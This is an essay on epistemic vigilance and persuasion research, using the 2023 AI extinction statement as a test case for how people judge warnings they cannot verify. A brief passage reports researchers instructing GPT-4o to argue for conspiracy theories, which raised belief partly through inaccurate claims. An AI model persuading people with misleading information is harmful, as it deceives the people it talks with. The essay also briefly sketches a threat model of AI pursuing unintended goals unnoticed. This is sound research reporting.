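# Epistemic vigilance and the credibility of AI extinction warnings

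## Two accounts of why people believe a speaker

Epistemic vigilance is the set of mental checks people use to guard against misinformation from others. The idea comes from cognitive science and offers one account of why people believe some speakers and not others. Persuasion research, a branch of social psychology, offers a different one. Warnings that few hearers can verify, such as an expert telling the public that artificial intelligence could end humanity, are a hard case for both accounts.

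On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence warning that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", grouping that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories, according to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. According to a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the statement was kept short because people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a succinct text might help them do so.

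The statement is so brief that it gives no probability, no account of how extinction would happen and no reasons. A reader has only the claim, the names and their own prior views about AI.

### Credibility in persuasion research

The persuasion account starts with who is named as the source. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale students short articles on four disputed questions of the day and changed only the name at the end. One article, on whether anyone could yet build a practicable atomic submarine, carried the name of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in some booklets and that of the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* in others. Beforehand, nearly 94 per cent of the students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with about 1 per cent for *Pravda*.

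Over the four topics, opinion moved towards the article's position in a net 23.0 per cent of cases when the source was trusted and 6.6 per cent when it was not. For submarines the figures were 36 per cent and zero, though these rest on only 25 and 36 readings. The students learned about equally well from both kinds of source, answering 84.0 and 81.5 per cent of questions correctly on a quiz about the facts. Over the next four weeks they tended to lose the link between the content and its source, and their initial scepticism about the distrusted articles faded. On this account, a message can become separated from the credibility of its source.

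Hovland and his collaborators came to define source credibility by two audience perceptions. Expertise is how far the audience thinks the speaker is in a position to make valid claims. Trustworthiness is how confident the audience is that the speaker means to pass on what he or she thinks is valid. The audience may be wrong about either.

In later experiments, expert speakers were sometimes more persuasive than non-experts, sometimes equally persuasive and sometimes less, as Petty and Cacioppo (1986) noted in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*. To explain this, they proposed a dual-process model in which people either weigh arguments with effort (the "central route") or rely on a simple cue, such as who is speaking (the "peripheral route"). They use "elaboration" to mean careful thought about information relevant to an issue. The less a person is willing or able to elaborate,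 the more these cues influence them.

An earlier experiment shows what the terms mean in practice. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, played 145 undergraduates a recording that argued for a compulsory examination before graduation. Some of them heard that the change might come the next year, others that it would take ten years and so would never affect them. The experimenters then varied two things:

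- *The source cue*, that is, information about who is speaking, which a listener can use without thinking about the case the speaker makes. Half the students learned that the recording drew on a report by the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education under a Princeton professor, and half that a class at a local high school had written the report.
- *Argument quality*. The strong version offered statistics, for instance that such exams had reversed a fall in test scores at other universities. The weak version leaned on opinion and anecdote, such as a friend of the author's who had taken the exam and now held a prestigious post.

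The students' attitudes depended mostly on the quality of the arguments when the exam threatened the students themselves, and mostly on the expertise of the source when the exam was ten years away. "Quality" here means the power to convince such an audience, which is different from logical soundness. The researchers chose as strong the arguments that drew mainly favourable thoughts from students in a pretest, and as weak those that drew mainly counterarguments.

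Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, had found a similar pattern in an experiment where a likeable or unlikeable university administrator gave either two or six arguments. Petty and colleagues objected that a listener can notice the number of arguments without thinking about any of them, so the number may also work as a cue. Chaiken's more lasting contribution was to explain why cues work. People learn rules of thumb from experience, such as the rule that what experts say is usually true. Applying this rule takes less effort than examining the arguments but is less reliable, so the model predicts that people will use it when the answer matters little to them. Chaiken's terms differ from Petty and Cacioppo's ("heuristic" and "systematic" for "peripheral" and "central"), but in both models, as Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) pointed out, persuasion can happen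 in two qualitatively different ways.

These models suggest that people will judge the extinction warning mainly by who signed it. A message could hardly be more personally relevant, which should motivate people to examine the arguments. But Petty and Cacioppo hold that people also need the ability to assess those arguments, and that a highly motivated person who lacks it may have to rely on cues such as the speaker's credibility. Very few members of the public can assess a forecast about future AI systems, and the 2023 statement gives them no argument to assess.

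### Why listeners who believe anything would not last

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) considers why people listen to one another at all. It introduced the term "epistemic vigilance" for a suite of mental mechanisms that guard against the risk of misinformation, and it gave an evolutionary reason to expect that humans have them.

Speakers' interests are a bigger problem for listeners than their honest mistakes. Other people are wrong about as often as we are, and they know things we don't, so even blind reliance on their competence might benefit us. But a listener wants true and relevant information, while a speaker wants to produce some effect in the listener, and sometimes a falsehood does that better than the truth. If speakers could exploit this freely, listening would do more harm than good.

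Hugo Mercier, a co-author, completed the argument in an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, crediting it to work by the biologist Richard Dawkins and a colleague in the 1970s and 1980s. Communication lasts only if both sides benefit from it on average. If senders lost by it, they would evolve to stop sending, and if receivers lost by it, they would evolve to stop receiving, much as animals that live in caves may lose their sight. Humans have not stopped, and they depend on what others tell them for nearly everything they do. So they must have some way of accepting enough good information and rejecting enough bad information to benefit overall.

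Mercier's animal examples show that friendly relations are neither necessary nor sufficient for honest communication. Some gazelles jump on the spot when wild dogs approach, which a sick or lame gazelle cannot do. The dogs can rely on the display as a sign that a chase would fail, so both sides avoid a pointless run. A mother and her foetus share far more interests than a gazelle and a dog, but the foetus has no honest way to signal how much food it needs. Each produces large quantities of hormones to shift the food supply in its own favour, and no information gets through. Communication works only if the receiver has some guarantee that the signal is honest. Anyone can say something false, so in human speech that guarantee has to come from the hearer's checks.

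An argument about average gains over evolutionary time implies that some filter exists, but it does not show which signs the filter responds to, or how well it copes with a press release from strangers about an unprecedented technology. Sperber and colleagues called several of their own assumptions rather speculative. Mercier accepts that the modern information environment differs greatly from the one in which the checks evolved, but he argues that people reject sound information more often than they accept falsehoods. In his view, those who hold false beliefs about vaccines or elections have nearly always heard the correct version and rejected it. If he is right, the main risk with extinction warnings is that the public will dismiss a sound one.

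### Vigilance without distrust

Mercier suggests that humans evolved from stubbornness towards openness as better checks made it safer to listen, rather than starting out gullible and growing more suspicious as liars took advantage. He draws on a comparison with chimpanzees, which generally pay no attention when someone points out where something is. Chimpanzees have little reason to trust many of those they live among and accept very little information from them, while humans accept far more. If the common ancestor of the two species resembled chimpanzees in this respect, the human line must have become more open. Mercier concedes that this is conjecture, since nobody knows exactly how those ancestors communicated, and living chimpanzees are not the ancestors. Still, the comparison makes it hard to assume that humans were originally gullible.

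Mercier now calls epistemic vigilance "open vigilance", which he describes as the same concept rebranded. The word "open" reflects his view that the checks function to let people be influenced by others when the others are right.

Vigilance in this sense is the opposite of blind trust, but it differs from distrust and is compatible with a great deal of trust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians pass within inches of one another without fear, yet each keeps track of where the others are heading and watches for the occasional absent-minded or aggressive person. This monitoring is mostly unconscious and does not spoil the walk, but people pay closer attention when something looks wrong. They can trust one another in the street largely because everyone is watchful.

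On a rival view, people believe first and doubt afterwards, if at all. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues showed participants statements about the meaning of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the word TRUE or FALSE. When something distracted participants from the verdict, they tended later to remember false statements as true, as though they had accepted them automatically. Sperber and his co-authors reply that it made no difference to participants that a Monishna is not a star, so they had no reason to spend effort on it. They cite later experiments by Hasson, Simmons and Todorov, in which the automatic acceptance disappeared for statements whose falsity would matter to a listener, such as that Patrick is a good father. They also argue, on logical grounds that seem to me independent of any experiment, that a person who doubts only when circumstances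 call for it must already be watching for such circumstances.

According to the theory, hearers make three checks. They check a claim's plausibility by comparing it with the beliefs they bring to mind to understand it. They judge the speaker's competence, or how likely the speaker is to hold true beliefs on the topic. They also judge the speaker's benevolence, or how likely the speaker is to share those beliefs with this audience rather than mislead it. A speaker who expects disbelief can still persuade hearers through argument, because they can judge the reasons offered without taking the speaker's word for the conclusion.

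### Where the accounts overlap and where they part

Competence and benevolence closely resemble Hovland's expertise and trustworthiness. Persuasion research also assumes that audiences care about being right. Petty and Cacioppo's first postulate is that people want to hold correct attitudes, and Chaiken treats both the quick rule and the slow examination as ways of judging whether a message is valid. Sperber and his co-authors cite both lines of work, but consider them only indirectly relevant to everyday communication.

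Persuasion researchers study what changes attitudes, which Petty and Cacioppo define as general evaluations of people, objects and issues. Their account covers anything that shifts an evaluation, including an attractive face or a pleasant association that has no bearing on the truth. In vigilance theory, by contrast, judging a speaker serves to protect the hearer from false beliefs, so the theory needs a special explanation for the influence of cues that carry no information about competence or honesty. Both accounts apply to the 2023 statement, which contains an evaluation (this should be a priority) and assumes a factual claim (extinction from AI is a real possibility). A reader could agree with the evaluation while hardly believing the factual claim.

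The accounts also differ on whether the content of a claim affects trust in its source. Sperber and colleagues say that it must. Suppose a hearer believes that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy, a trusted friend, says that Gil is only 22. Medical training takes too long for both to be true, so the hearer has to either stop believing that Gil is a doctor or trust Lucy less. The classic persuasion experiments leave little room for this, because the experimenter sets the speaker's credibility in advance and varies the message separately.

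Still, their own data offer some evidence of a connection. Petty and colleagues asked students how qualified the recording's author was, regardless of how they felt about what he said. On an 11-point scale, the Carnegie label raised the rating from 5.7 to 6.8, and strong arguments raised it even more, from 4.9 to 7.6. The researchers reported this among the checks that their manipulations had worked. The result concerns strong and weak arguments rather than plausible and implausible claims, so it supports the vigilance account only by analogy.

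Persuasion theory has since become subtler. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) lists five roles for the source in the current version of Petty and Cacioppo's model. A source can act as a cue, serve as evidence, alter people's confidence in their own thoughts, and affect the direction or the amount of their thinking. But Collins and colleagues observe that where the model addresses how source and argument combine, it adds their effects together. They favour models based on probability theory, in which source and message influence each other and an unexpected claim lowers the speaker's credibility, as vigilance theory also predicts.

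For a hearer who finds extinction by software absurd, Hinton's signature poses the same problem as Lucy's remark. The hearer can take the danger more seriously or think less of the judgement or motives of the people who warn of it. On the day of the statement, the *Los Angeles Times* asked in the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) whether the warning was a marketing ploy. This suspicion is consistent with both accounts. It may have arisen because the claim sounded incredible, or simply because several of the signatories ran companies that sell AI.

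## How a claim is checked against existing beliefs and arguments

A person who finds a warning incredible is comparing it with something they already believe. In vigilance theory this comparison is the plausibility check, which concerns the claim rather than the speaker. Sperber and colleagues give extreme cases in which hearers can judge a sentence almost entirely by its content. Without trusting the speaker, hearers can accept a logical proof or believe someone who says in French that they can say a few words of French. They will also reject "I am mute" from anyone who says it aloud. Hearers have to compare nearly everything else with their own beliefs, which may be wrong.

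### From understanding a sentence to doubting it

The check starts with comprehension, because hearers automatically bring some background beliefs to mind to understand a sentence. Sperber and his co-author Deirdre Wilson had earlier argued, in their relevance theory, that hearers look for an interpretation that makes the sentence worth their attention. New information can be worth attention because it combines with existing beliefs to support a conclusion that neither would support alone, makes the hearer more or less sure of a belief, or contradicts one. So people draw inferences from a sentence to understand it, and some of those inferences expose a contradiction, which prompts them to assess whether the claim is true.

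In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Mercier gave the example of someone telling him there is an elephant in his backyard. He has to picture it, which brings to mind what he knows about elephants and backyards, and the claim conflicts with most of that knowledge.

People rarely hesitate when their own senses contradict a belief. Someone who thinks Joan is in the garden and then hears her talking in the living room just changes their mind about where she is. Speech is different, because a speaker may be mistaken or dishonest. Sperber and colleagues describe three possible outcomes:

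- *The hearer rejects the claim.* A drunk in the street says there is a white elephant around the corner. The hearer has no reason to rely on him and dismisses what he says.
- *The hearer corrects the old belief.* Gil looks as if he is in his early twenties, but he says he is 29. He is an authority on his own age, and the hearer was only guessing from his appearance.
- *The hearer has to choose between the belief and the source.* This time it is Lucy who says that Gil must be in his early thirties. The hearer is confident in Lucy and also in their own estimate. One of the two has to give way, and it is not obvious which.

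When a claim conflicts with something the hearer already believes, the outcome depends on how firmly they hold that belief and how much they trust the speaker. Sperber and colleagues expect people to make the smallest change that restores coherence, which may mean doubting the speaker or giving up the belief. If neither is clearly easier, people become aware of the conflict and usually have to decide consciously.

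The same extinction warning can therefore lead to any of the three outcomes, depending on the reader. Someone who is sure that computers only do what they are told, and who has never heard of the signatories, can dismiss it as easily as the white elephant. Someone with no firm view of AI who knows Hinton's reputation may accept it. The difficult case is a reader who respects Hinton but is also sure that software cannot kill everyone.

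### A cheap check with blind spots

Nobody can compare each new claim with everything they know. Even bringing a modest set of beliefs to mind solely to test a claim would take a lot of effort. Sperber and colleagues propose that hearers save this effort by reusing the beliefs they already activated to understand the claim. They call the resulting assessment "imperfect but cost-effective".

Checking a claim against existing beliefs is imperfect because hearers judge it against whatever the sentence brings to mind. They may fail to think of something they know that would support the claim. By the same reasoning, a false claim can pass if the hearer does not recall the fact that contradicts it. Suppose two people who know the same things about computers hear that AI could end humanity. One thinks of a chatbot that recently got a simple sum wrong, and the other thinks of a program that beats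 every human chess player. The claim will probably sound sillier to the first person.

The 2023 statement listed AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, which readers already know can kill on a vast scale. The comparison may have made the claim about AI easier to accept, but it could also make it harder to accept, because most people can picture how a virus or a bomb kills, and the statement doesn't explain how AI would.

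Sperber and colleagues derive this mechanism from their account of comprehension and cite no experiment that tests it directly. The experimental evidence is about what happens afterwards, when a person who holds one belief hears another.

### When a claim fails the check

People who reject whatever contradicts their beliefs seem unable to correct their mistakes. Worse, a correction might strengthen the belief it contradicts, which is called a "backfire effect". Mercier thinks a claim that fails the check should leave the existing belief unchanged. If he believed the Nile was 5,000 miles long and someone told him it was 3,000, he would at worst ignore them and keep his estimate, not raise it to 6,000.

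A hearer who thinks a speaker's word is worthless has good reason to keep their existing belief, because the speaker's claim gives them no information in either direction. Becoming less confident in the claim would make sense only if they thought the speaker was more likely to make it when it was false than when it was true, as a practised liar might be.

The best-known evidence for backfire comes from an experiment on the Iraq War. As Mercier's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, described it, supporters of the war became more favourable to it after learning that nobody had found weapons of mass destruction. Mercier knew of one other documented case, involving a specific vaccine and one part of the population. He contrasted these with "dozens, if not hundreds" of experiments in which people who received a good argument, or facts from an authority they trusted, moved in the expected direction, though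 perhaps not as far as one would like. This is a specialist's estimate in conversation rather than a systematic count. It still suggests that people who warn about AI should worry more about having no effect on disbelief than about hardening it.

Mercier's point about the Nile applies only to the hearer's belief about the river's length. A hearer who still believes it is 5,000 miles long may also decide that the speaker knows little about rivers.

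### How far people move towards another person's answer

Psychologists who study advice-taking have measured how much people shift when they learn that someone else disagrees. A participant estimates a quantity, sees another person's estimate and then gives a final answer. The researchers calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| ÷ |advice − first answer|

Someone who first estimates 60, sees another person's estimate of 80 and settles on 65 has given the advice a weight of 5/20, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. If both people are equally well informed, splitting the difference (a weight of 0.5) is a sensible policy.

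People give advice much less weight than that. Mercier said in his interview that people move, on average, a third of the way towards the advice, while *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) gives a typical range of 20 to 30 per cent.

Discounting advice may be reasonable, because people know their own reasons for an answer but not their adviser's. However, they may also invent those reasons after the fact, or overrate their own ability. The psychologists Soll and Mannes found that people did overrate themselves relative to their advisers, but not by enough to explain how much they discounted advice.

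Trouche and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by deceiving people about their own opinions. They asked Americans online to estimate life expectancy in eight countries. Participants then saw each of their answers again, next to one that supposedly came from another participant, and could revise it. On one or two of the eight questions, the researchers switched the labels, so that the participant's original answer appeared as the other person's and a number they had not given for that country appeared as their own. Psychologists call this technique "choice blindness", because people often fail to notice such a switch. Between 68 and 84 per cent of participants in the four experiments said they had noticed nothing, and the analysis covers only them.

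If people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own answer, they should have preferred the "advice" on the switched questions, since their reasons supported it. Instead, in all four experiments, they leaned towards the number labelled as their own.

| Experiment | Weight given to ordinary advice | Weight given to their own answer when labelled as advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1: an arbitrary number labelled as the participant's own | 0.23 | 0.39 |
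| 2: answers to two questions exchanged | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 3: answers exchanged and each lowered by one year | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 4: answers exchanged, with instructions to respond quickly | 0.16 | 0.22 |

The weights in the last column are all well below 0.5. They are higher than those for ordinary advice, although in the fourth experiment the difference could easily be chance. The researchers suspect that repetition explains part of the difference. People tend to rate a statement as truer when they have come across it before, and participants had already thought of the disguised number once.

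The fourth experiment tested whether people need time to make up reasons for the answer they believe is theirs. Participants told to hurry discounted advice as much as the others did, and those who took longer did not discount it more. The time pressure was mild, since hurried participants took 5.4 seconds on average and the others took 6.3. Participants who made more accurate estimates did not discount advice more either. The researchers take this as evidence against the idea that people discount advice because they think highly of themselves, but that inference assumes that people who do well at the task tend to know it.

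Trouche and colleagues conclude that discounting is an immediate reaction to disagreement. They call it "vigilant conservatism" and suggest that it evolved because other people's interests rarely match our own. The experiments show that access to reasons cannot fully explain discounting, but are weaker evidence for the evolutionary claim. The researchers reach that claim largely by elimination and say its specific predictions need more data.

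Backfire was also rare in the first experiment. In 97 per cent of the 792 answers, the final estimate lay between the participant's first answer and the advice, so at most 3 per cent moved away from the advice, on a subject where few people have much at stake. The results also support Mercier's view that people reject sound information more often than they accept falsehoods. On the ordinary questions, the advice was always correct. Participants had no way of knowing this, and their caution left their final estimates less accurate than the advice on almost every question.

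Suppose a reader thinks the probability of human extinction from AI is 1 per cent, and an expert puts it at 10 per cent. With this degree of caution, represented by a weight of 0.2 on the expert's figure, the reader would move to 2.8 per cent. Averaging the two figures would give 5.5 per cent. The weight may well be lower for a reader who finds the expert's estimate absurd, since nobody in these experiments faced an estimate that seemed absurd to them.

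People discount advice less when the adviser is an expert or seems trustworthy for some other reason, and when adviser and hearer can exchange arguments. In *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?*, Mercier (2021) writes more generally that people reject messages that clash with their beliefs unless the source has earned their trust or offers good arguments.

### Argument as a way past the check

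Hearers check a claim's plausibility only against what they have in mind at the time, and a speaker can use argument to change what that is. This makes a hearer who tests claims for coherence easier to persuade than one who refuses to listen.

Sperber and colleagues illustrate this with two friends in Boston. Andy remarks that Steve doesn't seem to have a girlfriend these days. Barbara thinks he does, but Andy would probably disagree if she told him so. Instead she says that Steve has been visiting New York a lot lately. Andy may have noticed the visits himself, and if not, he will probably take her word for them. Once he thinks about why Steve might keep going to New York, a girlfriend there seems much more likely.

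Barbara is open about what she wants Andy to conclude, and he does not need to trust her about it. At most, he needs to trust her about the visits, which he has no reason to doubt. He also has to see that the visits support the conclusion. In a variation on the story, Andy mentions the visits himself but misses the connection. Barbara then adds no new facts and only has to say that a girlfriend in New York would explain them. In both versions, she brings to mind beliefs that Andy already had, or would readily accept, but had not considered in his first check.

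Mercier and Sperber built their argumentative theory of reasoning on this idea. They propose that the main function of reasoning is social. People reason to produce arguments that will convince others, and to evaluate other people's arguments so that they change their minds only when they should. Psychologists have usually assumed instead that reasoning exists to help individuals correct their intuitions and make better decisions.

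This theory predicts a bias that is hard to explain on the older view. When people look for reasons, they overwhelmingly find ones that support what they already think. This is a serious flaw in a tool for finding the truth on one's own, but it is expected in a tool for persuasion. The bias can even be efficient in a group whose members disagree but all want the right answer, because each person searches only for arguments for their own side and the others test them. Among people who already agree, the bias is dangerous because nobody tests the arguments and views tend to become more extreme.

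The argumentative theory depends on people judging arguments more fairly than they produce them. Mercier (2012), in *Some Clarifications About the Argumentative Theory of Reasoning*, explains that people lose out when they reject valuable information, so their evaluation should be as unbiased as possible. To the objection that people often ignore good arguments, he replies that someone with a strong commitment may reject a challenge without reasoning about it, perhaps to avoid looking inconsistent. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because whenever a good argument fails, a defender can say that the audience never evaluated it.

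### Proofs against confident wrong answers

Logic puzzles offer a cleaner test, because the researchers know which arguments are good. In one puzzle, Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at the unmarried Patrick, and if she is unmarried, the married Paul is looking at her. Most people wrongly answer that it is impossible to say, since they haven't been told whether Linda is married.

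In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) gave this puzzle to 215 people online and then showed each one a short written argument against their answer. The arguments came from earlier participants, so they had no expert authority behind them. Of the 166 people who gave the usual wrong answer, 65 (39 per cent) changed their minds, and 62 of those could explain the correct answer afterwards. None of the 19 people who had solved the puzzle changed their answer after seeing an argument for the wrong one.

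People who got the puzzle wrong were 75 per cent confident in their answer on average, but the more confident half were at least as likely to change their minds as the less confident half (42 against 36 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance). When the researchers showed people randomly chosen arguments from earlier participants, 49 per cent switched to the correct answer.

Participants were evidently following the logic of the argument rather than merely responding to something that sounded clever. The researchers tested this by changing the question to ask whether a married person was looking at another married person. "Cannot be determined" is then correct, and the old argument fails, though it mentions the same people and sounds much the same. Only one of the 26 people who had answered correctly changed her mind.

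Discussion did better than a single written argument. In a classroom experiment, 22 per cent of Swiss students got the right answer when working alone, and 63 per cent did after talking in small groups. In all 11 analysed groups where at least one member had solved the puzzle, the whole group adopted the solution. In five of them, a single student convinced companions who all agreed on the wrong answer. In four of the 11, the most confident member had not solved it.

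In other studies, confidence played a larger role. Trouche, Sander and Mercier describe an experiment by Zarnoth and Sniezek in which pairs worked on easy mathematical problems. In 12 pairs the more confident partner was wrong, and seven of those pairs still adopted the wrong answer. Aramovich and Larson found that a lone group member with the right answer may also keep quiet for lack of confidence. A good argument can therefore outweigh confidence, but only if someone who understands it is willing to make it.

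People tend not to expect argument to work this well. Mercier, Trouche and colleagues asked Americans, Indians, Japanese, European managers and psychologists of reasoning how well people would solve another standard logic problem alone and in groups. All of them underestimated how much discussion helps, even after they learned the correct answer.

### How arguments spread, and what happens when they are incomplete

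For an unfamiliar claim to spread through a population, the people it convinces must be able to convince others. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017), in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, gave puzzles to 226 first-year students in 12 groups of up to 25. Half the groups could discuss the puzzles with the people sitting around them. The others could see their neighbours' answers but could not speak. The correct answer spread quickly in the groups that talked, even when only 2 of 14 students had it at first. Students who could only see others' answers improved no faster than they had when working alone. In one discussion group, nobody started with the correct answer and nobody found it.

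The silent students knew what others thought but not why, much like someone reading the list of signatures on the 2023 statement. The comparison is loose, because the students' neighbours were fellow students with no special knowledge of logic, while the signatories included leading experts on AI.

The researchers then passed written arguments along chains of people online. Each participant who started with the wrong answer and came to understand the right one wrote an explanation, and the researchers showed some of these to the next set of participants. Stories usually lose detail when people pass them on, but these arguments were as persuasive after eight rounds as at the start. People rebuilt the argument from their own understanding instead of copying the words, and some wrote clearer versions than the ones they had read.

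An incomplete argument, such as a remark that Linda's marital status makes no difference, changed the minds of 22 per cent of participants who had the wrong answer, compared with 50 per cent for a complete argument. Most of those it persuaded had worked out the rest themselves, since 18 of the 26 could then write a complete argument. A compressed argument can succeed, but the hearer has to supply what is missing, which takes much longer for a claim about the future of a technology than the few seconds it takes for the Linda problem.

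### Arguing with a chatbot about conspiracy theories

One objection is that few people care whether Linda is married. Mercier's favourite reply is the story of Bertrand Russell, David Hilbert and others, who spent years trying to build simple logical foundations for mathematics. He says they gave up at once when Kurt Gödel proved that it could not be done. But this is an anecdote about a handful of mathematicians, who were better placed than almost anyone to check the proof.

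Experiments on conspiracy theories are more informative, because the participants were ordinary people and the beliefs often mattered to them. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence they thought supported it. Participants then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, which the researchers had instructed to respond to that evidence. A comparison group discussed an unrelated subject with it. The conversations about the conspiracy theories reduced belief in them by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect was as large two months later. It appeared even among people who considered the belief important to their identity.

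In a 2025 follow-up, the same researchers varied the model's instructions to find out why the conversations worked. The effect persisted under most of these changes but disappeared when the model had to persuade people without using facts or evidence. Another 2025 study, by Esther Boissin and colleagues, found that the conversations worked about equally well when participants believed they were talking to a human expert. Both results suggest that people were responding to the content of the arguments more than to the novelty of talking to a machine.

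These conversations had advantages that a public warning lacks. The model had information about which evidence each person found convincing, so it could address the beliefs that supported the theory, much as Barbara did with Andy. It could also answer objections immediately. And it argued against a claim that most of society already rejects, whereas a warning of extinction asks people to accept one that many find far-fetched. Even with these advantages, the conversations reduced belief by only a fifth on average.

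In further experiments released in 2026, Costello and other colleagues instructed GPT-4o to argue for conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. It raised belief in the theories about as much as it lowered belief when it argued against them. It was much less able to promote them when the researchers told it to use only accurate information. In a short conversation, people can judge whether alleged facts support a conclusion, but they usually cannot tell whether those facts are true.

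### Arguments with premises the hearer cannot check

To be persuaded by an argument, people must accept its premises and see that the conclusion follows from them. The logic puzzles test only the second step. The puzzle states that Paul is married and Patrick is not, so nobody can reject the proof by disputing those facts. Claidière and colleagues chose problems whose answers follow from things participants already agree on. Even under these ideal conditions, a single written argument did not persuade at least half of the people who had the wrong answer.

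A hearer can also respond to an argument about the real world by rejecting one of its premises instead of accepting its conclusion. Barbara's argument makes it awkward for Andy to accept that Steve's visits point to a girlfriend and still insist that Steve has none. But if Andy were certain that Steve was single, he could resolve the contradiction by doubting the visits, or by deciding that Steve goes to New York for work. Sperber and colleagues expect people to make the smallest revision that removes a contradiction. For a hearer who finds a conclusion absurd, that will often mean dropping a premise they accepted only on the speaker's word.

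A long argument can be very hard to evaluate. A typical argument for extinction risk is that companies will build AI systems more capable than people, that some of these systems will pursue goals their makers did not intend, and that people will fail to notice or stop them in time. Each premise depends on further claims about how developers train such systems and how well they can control them. Very few hearers can check any of this for themselves.

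Length makes the problem worse even for a sympathetic hearer. Suppose a valid argument has five premises, and the hearer thinks each is 80 per cent likely to be true if the ones before it are. The probability that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. With ten such premises it is about 11 per cent. These figures are minimum probabilities for the conclusion, because it could still be true for some other reason. Even 11 per cent would be alarming if the conclusion is human extinction. But someone who began by thinking the conclusion absurd is unlikely to give every premise 80 per cent, and at 50 per cent each, the minimum for ten premises is about one in a thousand.

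In conversation, a speaker who hears which premise a person doubts can defend just that one. Someone making a case in a newspaper article or a public statement has to guess which objections people will raise and cannot reply to any they miss. Mercier thinks it is reasonable to ignore most of what contradicts our beliefs in such settings, because we often cannot tell where the information comes from or argue with its source.

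According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation*, discussion improves reasoning when group members have common incentives but disagree about something. Students solving a puzzle together easily meet that condition. It is less clear that a member of the public shares incentives with the head of an AI company, and a reader who suspects that an extinction warning is a marketing ploy will think they do not.

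When hearers cannot check a premise, the speaker can offer another argument for it, but that argument will have premises too. Most people eventually reach a claim that they can only accept or reject on someone's authority. "The leading researchers in the field believe this" is also an argument, and Mercier points out that people evaluate such arguments with the same intuitions about competence and benevolence that they apply to any speaker. Claidière and colleagues suggest that argument helped some very counterintuitive scientific theories win their first supporters, while most people today accept them because they trust teachers and scientists. An argument for extinction risk could spread the same way, convincing specialists who can test its premises and reaching everyone else mainly through trust in those specialists.

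## How hearers judge competence and benevolence

Someone who accepts a claim on a specialist's authority still has to decide which specialists to believe. According to Sperber and colleagues, a reliable informant must be both competent and benevolent. A speaker who does not care whether a statement is true lacks benevolence in this sense, even if they wish no one harm.

A speaker can meet one condition and not the other, as when a loving parent gives bad medical advice or a skilled accountant hides a fraud. Both conditions also depend on the topic, the audience and the circumstances. Sperber and colleagues give the example of Joan, whom people can generally trust about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. She knows just as much about prints when she is selling, but she gains if the buyer thinks highly of the one on offer.

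Ideally, hearers would assess a speaker separately for each claim. People are often willing to do this, but they also rely on general impressions of a person, which take less effort. General impressions are risky for judging a warning of extinction from AI, because the warning covers several topics. Someone can be an authority on how AI systems learn but know little about how governments would respond to a dangerous system.

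### Evidence of competence

The simplest evidence of competence is that the speaker was in a position to find out. Someone who has just come in from the garden is a better source on whether it is raining than a cleverer person who has spent the day in a basement. Forecasts are harder to judge this way because nobody has seen the event. An engineer at an AI company may have worked with systems the public has never seen. That gives her better access to what AI can do now, but not to what it will eventually do to humanity.

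Past accuracy is most useful for judging a speaker's competence when hearers can check the speaker's claims often and the topic stays the same. A weather forecaster's audience finds out every day whether the forecast was right. Nobody has a record of predicting human extinction, so hearers have to go by a speaker's record on other questions, such as how fast AI would improve. That record is informative only if those questions call for the same knowledge as predicting extinction.

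People can recognise a skill from its results even if they could not explain it. Customers do not have to understand engines to notice that a mechanic's repairs work. But building a capable AI system is stronger evidence that someone can build AI than that they can forecast its effects.

Hearers who cannot judge a speaker's competence and benevolence for themselves can rely on the judgment of someone who can. Patients infer from a medical degree that better-qualified doctors have tested its holder. The patients are then trusting the examiners' competence and honesty as well as the doctor's.

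### Evidence of benevolence

A speaker's short-term incentives can outweigh a good character. Mercier gives the example of poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. It would be foolish to believe what a friend says about his cards during a game, even if one would happily lend him money the next morning.

Shared long-term interests encourage honesty. Relatives, friends and colleagues will need one another again, so they usually lose more from a broken relationship than they gain from a lie. However, Sperber denied in *An Evolutionary perspective on testimony and argumentation* (2001) that the prospect of future dealings is enough to keep people honest. The philosopher Kourken Michaelian summarises Sperber's reasons in *The Evolution of Testimony* (2013). A lie is sometimes more believable than the truth. Audiences care about loyalty as well as accuracy. And hearers may have to keep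 listening to someone who has lied to them, because nobody else has the information.

People who warn about AI share everyone's long-term interest in human survival, but they may also have a short-term interest in attention, funding or sales. Hearers have to judge which interest explains the warning.

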